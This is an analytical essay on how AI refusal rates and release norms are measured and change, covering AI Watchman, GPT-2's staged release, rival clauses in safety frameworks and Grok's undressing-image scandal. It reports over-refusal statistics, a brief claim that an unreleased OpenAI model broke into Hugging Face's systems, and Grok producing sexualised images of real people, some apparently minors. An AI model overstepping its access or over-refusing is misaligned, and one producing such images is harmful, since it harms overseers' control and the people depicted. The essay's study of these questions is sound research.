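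AI Watchman also tests OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that the researchers believe checks text in ChatGPT. The filter flagged 2.4% of the pages, usually for violence. One was a biography of Joe Biden that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. The filter's results stayed constant while refusals by the GPT models rose and fell, so the models' behaviour changed independently of enforcement.

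The researchers detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to four pages or fewer. In the round dated 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20% when it declined two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its replies mentioned dosages and dangerous procedural details. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30%.

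To see whether chance could explain the abortion result, the researchers sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. If it had refused "Abortion" at that rate all summer, there would have been only about a 1.4% chance (0.12²) of seeing no refusal in two earlier rounds in a row, so the change was probably real.

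GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although no earlier round had recorded a refusal. A page with that refusal rate has a one in four chance of not being refused in any single round. One attempt per fortnight is therefore too few to show a change on a single page.

### Coincidence with political events

Both changes coincided with related news. The press was covering ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, and on 3 September the Texas legislature passed a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues say OpenAI may have been responding to pressure from such events, but acknowledge they can't establish this.

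The dates are approximate. A round takes about ten days, and the system labels every answer with the date its batch finished. Some answers dated 2 September may come from late August, and the change behind them could have happened at any point since the previous round.

A jump in a refusal rate can also match a news story by coincidence. AI Watchman tracks 260 refusal rates, for 52 categories in each of five systems, and some will jump by chance. Most social issues are in the news in any given fortnight, so a researcher who looks for a matching story after seeing a jump will usually find one.

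The stricter treatment of Israel probably wasn't a company-wide decision, because that would probably have affected OpenAI's newest model, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter on the subject. OpenAI may have been testing a new rule on one model, as the researchers suggest, but it may equally have made a technical change unrelated to Israel. For abortion, a general tightening on medical instructions would explain GPT-5's replies just as well as the Texas bill would. Pages about other drugs could help distinguish these two explanations, because a general rule should affect them too.

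Cen, Ilyas and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions had answers that election news could change, such as who would win. Others concerned settled facts about the election or the candidates, and 32 came from unrelated tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. An update to the whole model should affect answers to all three kinds of question, while news should affect only the first.

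The abrupt change in GPT-4o's answers around 2 October was easy to explain, because OpenAI moved users to a newer version then. But answers from several Claude and GPT models had all changed on 3 September, and the researchers found no cause. Rival companies seldom update their models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software is a plausible explanation.

The shift was also partly a change in wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict vote shares both before and after the shift, but began to apologise for declining. Later that month, its answers changed only on the news-sensitive questions, even though it had no access to the news. A change confined to one subject is therefore still weak evidence that an event caused the change.

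### Refusals and warnings at a single moment

Counting refusals misses the common case where a model answers but adds a warning. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) argue in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* that models have shifted from refusing sensitive requests to answering them with warnings. They chose 200 books that Americans had formally asked schools or libraries to remove or restrict, and matched them with 200 books from similar periods and genres that had no record of such a request. They gave six models 17 prompts about each book.

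Only 30 of the 40,800 responses (0.07%) were refusals. Warning phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of responses about challenged books and 33.3% of responses about the other books. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This is good evidence that these models discuss challenged books freely, though they tend to be more cautious about them. It does not show a shift, because the researchers collected all the responses in February 2026, and earlier models may never have refused to discuss *To Kill a Mockingbird*. There is a small reason to doubt a shift, since GPT-4o, the study's only model from 2024, refused just 1 of 6,800 prompts and so was no stricter than the newer models. A better test would put the same prompts to open-weight models from 2022 and 2023, which still behave as they did when people downloaded them.

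The warning gap also depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. It was 19 points when the researchers asked for a library catalogue note on why a book had been challenged, but it disappeared when they asked for the book's most controversial or explicit scenes. Part of the 19-point gap comes from the question itself, because a reply explaining that parents complained about explicit scenes will contain the word "explicit", which the researchers' software counts as a warning. A later study with different prompts could therefore report a shift even if the models had not changed.

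### Stated rules and actual answers

Asking a model about its own rules may be an easier way to find the boundary, but only if its descriptions match its behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how closely they match. Four models described their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, including whether they allowed exceptions and whether phrasing mattered. The study sorted these descriptions into types, such as absolute refusal or refusal with exceptions, and compared them with the models' answers to standard test prompts. The audit produced 47,496 observations.

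| Model | Share of answers that matched its description |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to refuse all requests for religious proselytising but then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories in which the model gave no usable description.

The "policy" in this audit is text a model generated about itself, not a document its developer published. So a low score does not show that OpenAI or Meta fails to enforce its usage policy, and a change in how a model describes its rules is not evidence of a new policy. Some mismatches may not be failures, since many people would see nothing wrong with a post promoting Hinduism. When Microsoft's cloud filter blocked a request, Mittal also counted that as a refusal by the model, which mixes the filter's enforcement with the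 model's own behaviour.

In the audit, GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful prompts in their original form but only 23% after changes such as slang, misspelling or translation. Researchers who test only one version of each request could therefore mistake a change in how a model handles that wording for a change in the boundary.

### Why a refusal rate might fall

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which people consider 100 harmful and 900 harmless. It refuses 17% of the requests, and a year later it refuses 12%. At least four different changes could produce this fall.

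| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 17% |
| Better classifier | 90 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 12% |
| Looser threshold | 70 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 12% |
| Different mix of requests | 23 of 29 | 97 of 971 | 12% |
| Changed norm, judged by the old standard | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 12% |

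Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so they cannot show by themselves whether a model refuses fewer of these prompts because its classifier improved or because its threshold was loosened. Researchers need to test harmful requests as well, since a better classifier reduces both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, while a looser threshold reduces wrongful refusals but lets more harmful requests through.

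A chatbot's overall refusal rate can fall because users send fewer harmful requests, even if it treats each kind of request exactly as before. The rate can also change with the countries that requests concern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 14% of requests for politically critical flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions, compared with 34% for restrictive ones. At those rates, a test with equal numbers of each would give an overall refusal rate of 24%, and one with three restrictive jurisdictions for every permissive one would give 29%. Using the same set of requests each time removes this problem.

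In the last row, people have come to accept 50 requests that they used to consider harmful, and the developer has stopped refusing them. By the old standard, the chatbot has become much less safe. By the new standard, it refuses 30 of 50 harmful requests and 90 of 950 harmless ones. Only a new survey about the same requests can show that the standard has changed. An announcement, such as OpenAI's in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom", shows what the developer intended but not whether the public agreed.

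A new model can combine several of these changes, so researchers should test it alongside the old one on the same day. They should also check whether their measuring tools have changed. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a text is, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of models. Researchers can avoid this problem by storing every answer and rescoring them all with one version of the tool.

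### A minimal study

A study that could separate these explanations would need five parts:

1. *Requests.* Researchers write 300 requests and use a first survey to sort them into 100 that nearly everyone thinks a model should answer, 100 that nearly everyone thinks it should refuse, and 100 that divide people. They keep half of each group secret so that developers can't train on them.
2. *Behaviour and enforcement.* Every two weeks, they send each request in four phrasings, five times each, to models from several developers. They record answers, warnings, partial answers, refusals and filter blocks separately. They also test an open-weight model on their own computers. Its parameters cannot change, so a shift in its results would reveal a fault in the method.
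3. *Opinion.* Twice a year, they ask 1,000 adults in each country whether a model should answer the contested requests, what they think most other people would say, and what they think models do now. They repeat some of the clear requests as a check.
4. *Policy.* They save every version of each developer's usage policy and behaviour specification. Readers who don't know the dates then judge which of the 300 requests each version allows.
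5. *Predictions.* When a relevant law or scandal is approaching, they publish in advance which requests it should affect and in which direction.

With 1,000 people in each survey, a difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points between two surveys could easily be due to chance (1.96 × √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 0.044). The behavioural part requires 6,000 answers from each model per round, fewer than Cen and colleagues collected on a typical day. Sending short requests would also cost far less than sending whole Wikipedia pages. Dai and colleagues estimated that running AI Watchman weekly on its three main models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and warned that repeating each query could multiply this a hundredfold.

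The norm has probably moved if people change their minds about the contested requests, think others have too, and still agree about the clear ones. If several developers' models then begin to answer more of the contested requests while their error rates on the clear ones stay the same, the developers have probably followed the norm. If the models change before opinion does, people may have got used to the new answers. If one developer's models change and opinion does not, the cause is probably inside that company or pressure on it alone.

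## Withholding a model and the argument that others will release it anyway

In February 2019, OpenAI tried to start a norm among AI developers before most people had seen the outputs it was worried about. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several fairly coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. AI researchers usually let anyone download their finished models, so OpenAI's decision broke with what its peers expected.

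The method behind GPT-2 was familiar. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the main novelty was its size of 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for its predecessor. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, according to the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It also argued that researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, however dangerous this particular model was.

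OpenAI released the model in four steps:

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report, and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

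OpenAI worked out its release plan as it went. In February it looked as though the company might never release the larger versions, and OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, according to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research.

Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and objected that nobody could check results from a model they couldn't obtain. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that someone had raised the issue, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Shevlane found that researchers also objected to receiving each version on the same day as everyone else, apart from a small access programme, although they thought they were well placed to find out how dangerous it was.

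Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, tried to estimate how long others would need to reproduce GPT-2. The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so 80 processors could probably train it in a month. Renting them would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or $100,000 with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) concluded that withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. But he also concluded that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

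### Replication and full release

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy of GPT-2 with free computing time that Google gave researchers, and announced a plan to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided not to publish it. By then it was clear that the copy was worse than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. Leahy described the decision as mostly symbolic, a gesture of cooperation made before somebody succeeded in matching the original model.

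Leahy disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-2 but still withheld a copy of the model, partly because cooperation among developers seemed worthwhile. That decision comes close to the conditional preference that defines a social norm. It is weak evidence of the norm's strength, though, because the copy was poor and Leahy gave up almost nothing by keeping it private.

Other developers also showed restraint. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news, in stages. Hugging Face withheld a large conversational model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible", because more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2 but nobody had published a full-size model. Within days, two researchers at Brown University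 published a similar model of that size, partly to prove that it could be done.

OpenAI's own evidence was mixed. In one test by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI had also watched forums where people organised disinformation and harassment, but it found only talk of misuse and no working tools. Most of the people discussing misuse had little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to the press coverage of GPT-2, so announcing that the model was too dangerous to publish had apparently drawn the attention of the people OpenAI was worried about.

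In November OpenAI published the full model. It cited the lack of misuse and the benefits it had seen, such as tools that complete code and correct grammar. Solaiman and colleagues had also concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway.

It's hard to say whether the nine-month delay helped. The absence of misuse might mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or that the delay had given people time to prepare, and there is no way to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once. OpenAI also conceded that it could not observe the most capable attackers, such as governments. If the model from Brown was a fair substitute, the delay kept the public from getting a system of this size for about six months.

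### Which parts of the norm survived

Few developers copied the practice of releasing successively larger versions of a model and watching for harm between releases. The practice of releasing a model to a limited audience first lasted much longer. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its next language model, to a limited group through an API in 2020, and the next prominent case of withholding, Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, also involved giving access to selected users. Solaiman and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that developers vet researchers once and then share several models with them on the same terms.

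More developers also began publishing assessments of their models' risks. Anthropic published a framework in 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. This looks like a cascade, though some companies may be complying with rules in California, New York and the European Union that now build on these frameworks.

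It is less clear whether the norm explains why large companies kept their best models' parameters private. Companies that sell access to a model have a good commercial reason not to give it away. Shevlane's interviews suggest that practicality mattered too, since people concerned about risk tended to start from what they could control, and parameters are easier to control than ideas. Some of them thought the paper describing GPT-3 was more dangerous than the model, because it showed rivals how much they could gain by making models bigger. OpenAI delayed its papers on the subject for some months before publishing them.

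Coordination between developers before a release was the least successful. OpenAI had struggled to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2, since researchers normally keep unpublished work private. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that developers set up channels for sharing this information, because the effect of one group's decision often depends on what the others decide. Shevlane concluded that the research field was close to anarchic because people able to build a given model worked in many universities and companies and had no obligations to each other. The researchers who opposed restrictions mostly told Shevlane that trying to control AI was futile, and seldom that it was harmless.

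### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

In 2022 developers of image generators had to judge whether others would release similar models even if they withheld their own. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a small group in April, then admitted people from a waiting list. It had removed explicit images from the training data, and its rules banned sexual, violent and political pictures. In August, Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, a model of broadly similar ability. Solaiman records that the company had begun with a hosted version, but the model leaked before the company could carry out its plan. The licence prohibited various harmful uses and the software came with a filter, but anyone running the model on their own computer could switch the filter off.

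On 20 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the White House's national security adviser and its science office. She complained that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornography, some of it depicting real people, and pictures of beaten Asian women, and she contrasted Stable Diffusion with models whose developers had set limits. She asked officials to consider export controls, but the government imposed none on the model.

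Eight days after the letter, OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2, attributing the decision to better filters and what it had learned from early users. In November, Google announced a narrow public trial of its Imagen generator, which it had refused to release in May because of the potential for misuse and bias. OpenAI had already been letting in large numbers of people in July, before Stable Diffusion came out, so competition may only have hurried a decision it was going to make anyway. The dates are therefore consistent with a reverse cascade, in which one developer's release leads others to stop withholding their models, but they don't establish that one occurred.

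OpenAI and Google also gave more people access to their models, but they kept their bans on sexual images and did not publish the parameters. Stability AI became stricter with version 2 of Stable Diffusion, which it trained in November on data filtered to remove sexual images. After users complained, it loosened the filter in a version released in December. These changes did not affect people who had already downloaded the first version.

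### The argument from availability

The belief that control is futile can be set out as an argument for release:

1. An equivalent model is already available, or soon will be.
2. So our release will add little harm.
3. Withholding would cost users the benefits of the model and gain nothing.

The argument depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, then asks how much of that harm occurs without open models and which defences already exist. Next, the assessor examines the evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily people could defend against the addition, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found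 that research on misuse had often skipped some of these steps, so for many threats nobody could say whether open models increased the harm. Showing that a model can write a phishing email, for instance, does not establish marginal risk, because criminals could already write their own.

**An equivalent is or soon will be available.** There is a large difference between "is" and "soon will be". If an equivalent will appear later, the harm that an early release adds is roughly

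*(harm per month with the release − harm per month without it) × months until the equivalent appears.*

Releasing a model that leads to 50 extra frauds a month adds 300 frauds if rivals need six months to catch up, and 25 if they need two weeks. Even a short lead matters if the harm is irreversible, as it would be if someone used the model to engineer an epidemic during those two weeks.

OpenAI argued in a cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. This is plausible, and the history of GPT-2 supports it. But OpenAI doesn't say when others will catch up, and an imitation may not be equivalent to the original, as Leahy discovered. A restricted service also differs from an unrestricted download. DALL-E 2 was already available when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, but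 its restrictions were meant to prevent pornography of real people.

The belief that others will release a model anyway can also become true because developers hold it. Developers that would withhold a model if the others did will release it if they expect somebody else to. The leading developer has the least excuse for reasoning this way, because no equivalent model exists yet and its own release would create one.

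Before releasing a model, a developer can test the claim that doing so would add little harm. In August 2025, after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had published strong open-weight models, OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking. It remained less capable in those fields than o3, a model OpenAI offered only as a service. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The comparison is much better evidence than a general remark that rivals are catching up, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

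Withholding a model deprives users of its benefits, but it can also gain time. People used GPT-2 for writing tools, games and medical question-answering prototypes, and Howard's point about defenders applies to many later models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. That time is useful only if somebody independent can use it, so the same paper proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Auditors picked by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results.

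The third premise also assumes that a developer must either release a model fully or withhold it entirely. A hosted service gives most users most of the benefit, and the developer can still change its limits or shut it down. People who need to study or modify the parameters benefit much less, so the dispute over open weights is harder to settle than the one over waiting lists.

### What comparisons with existing tools leave out

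Small increases in harm can accumulate across releases. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each raises the harm from some kind of misuse by 10% over the level it found. Each developer can truthfully report a modest marginal risk, but by the end the harm is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). This happens when each model is a little more capable, cheaper or more convenient than the one before. If the ten models are perfect substitutes, the last nine add nothing.

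The calculation also depends on resetting the baseline at each release, so the tenth developer compares its model with the ninth developer's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, uses a fixed baseline in one place. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, even if rivals already sell equally capable models. But when OpenAI's reviewers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models, which changes as those companies release new ones.

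Defenders of the marginal-risk argument reasonably say that if nine equivalent models are already on the internet, a tenth developer cannot undo the damage by withholding its own, and it seems odd to blame that developer for harm that would have happened anyway. They are probably right about a single company's decision on a given day. But if every company follows this reasoning, it permits a series of steps that together lead to a result none of them might have chosen all at once.

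Ease of use matters too. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues compared language models to a popular deepfake app and to LOIC, a tool for knocking websites offline. Both tools let unskilled people do what experts already could. If 1,000 people want to fake a photograph and know how, and another 100,000 want to but don't know how, a one-click tool can multiply the harm without adding any new capability. A capability should therefore count as already available only if the same people can get it with the same effort. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, since a harm can count as new if existing tools could not cause it at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost.

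### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

The argument from availability has also entered developers' written commitments. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework. It covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if:

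- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars, so a rival's erotic chatbot would not trigger the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement accompanying the document, summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

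The conditions are stricter than the short version suggests. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has already developed or released such a system, not just forecast that one will, and outsiders would learn of any change. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it does stop OpenAI from matching its least careful competitor. But that competitor still determines how far OpenAI can lower its protections. If OpenAI's protections stood at 10 on some scale and a rival released a similar model at 3, the third condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has been met. Each of a series of small reductions might pass as not "meaningful".

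The clause expresses what Bicchieri calls a conditional preference. OpenAI intends to keep its strictest safeguards as long as other developers with equally dangerous models keep comparable ones.

This wording still appears to be in force in December 2026, but it may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite because its models were approaching the highest thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had found early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices,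 according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI did not use the clause to justify continuing with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The danger in this case came from testing the model inside the company, and a rival's carelessness would not have made OpenAI's computers more secure.

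Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in February 2025, when it wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

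The change was less sudden than it looked. Earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, as an employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

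Anthropic's reasoning nonetheless goes further than OpenAI's clause. OpenAI allows itself to relax a safeguard after confirming that a rival has built or released something dangerous without comparable protection. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected rivals not to stop, which is the "soon will be" version of the first premise. That expectation may well have been right, but keeping the promise would have given rivals at least one reason to think a joint pause was possible.

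OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI argued that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules, and that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify the first limit, a penalty for exceeding it, or who would check compliance. Without someone to check, a developer that kept to the limit would have to guess whether its rivals were doing the same, much as OpenAI had to guess in 2019 who else was about to publish a model like GPT-2.

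## Pressure for more restriction: Grok's undressing images

A developer that expects its rivals to release a tool anyway may still withhold its own if outsiders make releasing it expensive enough. In the two-developer game described earlier, a developer that cares only about money, and not about the norm, earns 1 more by releasing, whatever the other does. If critics can add a cost of more than 1 to releasing, even this developer earns more by withholding, whatever the other does. Pressure here means a credible cost of releasing, one that the developer believes somebody can and will impose.

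The likelihood and timing of a penalty matter as well as its size. If there is a 10% chance that a regulator will fine a developer $300 million in three years, the expected cost is $30 million, and the managers who made the decision may have left by then. If a country blocks the service and this costs the developer $1 million a day, the loss reaches $30 million in 30 days, and the developer can get the block lifted by changing the product.

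| Source of pressure | What it can impose | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Public complaints, police reports, lawsuits | Complaints within hours; judgments often take years |
| Journalists | Embarrassment, and evidence that others can use | Days |
| Researchers who count harms | Figures on the scale of a problem | Days to weeks |
| Advertisers | Lost revenue | Days |
| App stores | No new downloads; existing users keep the app | Hours to days |
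| Prosecutors | Investigations, charges, penalties | An announcement in a day; results in months or years |
| Regulators | Orders and fines; in some countries, a block | Blocks within days; fines often take years |
| Legislators | New crimes and new duties for companies | Months to years |

Regulators are usually slow to impose the largest fines. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover but sets a very high threshold for banning a platform (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission, which enforces that law against the largest platforms, opened a case against Meta in April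 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings about scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Emergency powers can be slow too. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that Ofcom needs about as much evidence for an interim order disrupting a service as for a full one. A court also has to approve the order. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases.

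### How the images spread

xAI had built Grok into Musk's social network X. Grok was the only mainstream language model marketed as sexually permissive, according to NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), and it had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month. X had also published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

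In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a request such as "put her in underwear", and the Grok account would publicly post the altered image. Grok made and shared the image in one step, whereas users of a separate undressing app have to find somewhere to share the images they make.

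One target was Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told Nolan (2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*) that users had made explicit images from photographs on her profile, including some that depicted her as a minor. She also said that X removed her paid verified status after she complained publicly. Other victims said that X had not answered their reports and that the images stayed online.

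### Estimates of the number of images

Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), analysed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or 85% of Grok's output. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 undressing images an hour. This comparison probably overstates the difference, since "sexually suggestive" covers more than undressing, but even a large correction would leave Grok far ahead.

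AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and that 2% appeared to be minors. The first figure may differ from Oh's 85% because the researchers used different categories, or because they studied different days and images.

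Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher. The other two estimates make a total of about that size plausible. If Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour (6,700 ÷ 0.85) and 2% showed apparent minors, it would have posted 23,000 images of apparent minors in about six days. These images may not all have been illegal, because the law on child abuse material does not cover every picture of a child in little clothing.

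All these researchers classified images by what they showed, so they could not tell from the images whether the people in them had consented. Some of the images may have shown the users themselves, or people who don't exist. The counts are therefore a better measure of how much sexualised material Grok produced than of how many people it harmed.

### From a warning to a limit on the tool

X first responded at the start of January, when its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk called efforts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern. On 7 January, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making such images of well-known women and of minors.

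| January 2026 | Pressure from outside | Response by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Complaints from victims, press reports | Warning to users |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| By 9 January | Britain's prime minister is open to banning X; three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | Image generation on X for paying users only (9 January) |
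| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | New restrictions, later that day |
| 26 January | European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

Limiting the tool to paying users probably reduced the number of images, since most users do not pay, but it still made the same images for those who did. A spokesperson for Britain's prime minister objected that X had simply turned the ability to make unlawful images into "a premium service", Nolan reported. In theory, card details would help the police identify offenders, but Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, said that people can give false information and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone afterwards does not prevent the image from being made. St. Clair said that many of the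 accounts targeting her were already verified.

### What the restrictions of 14 January left open

X announced two limits on 14 January. The first stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and it applied to all users everywhere. The second blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Users in those places could try to get round the block by using a VPN to appear to be in another country.

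The announcement covered the Grok account and Grok inside X, but not the separate Grok app. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant either.

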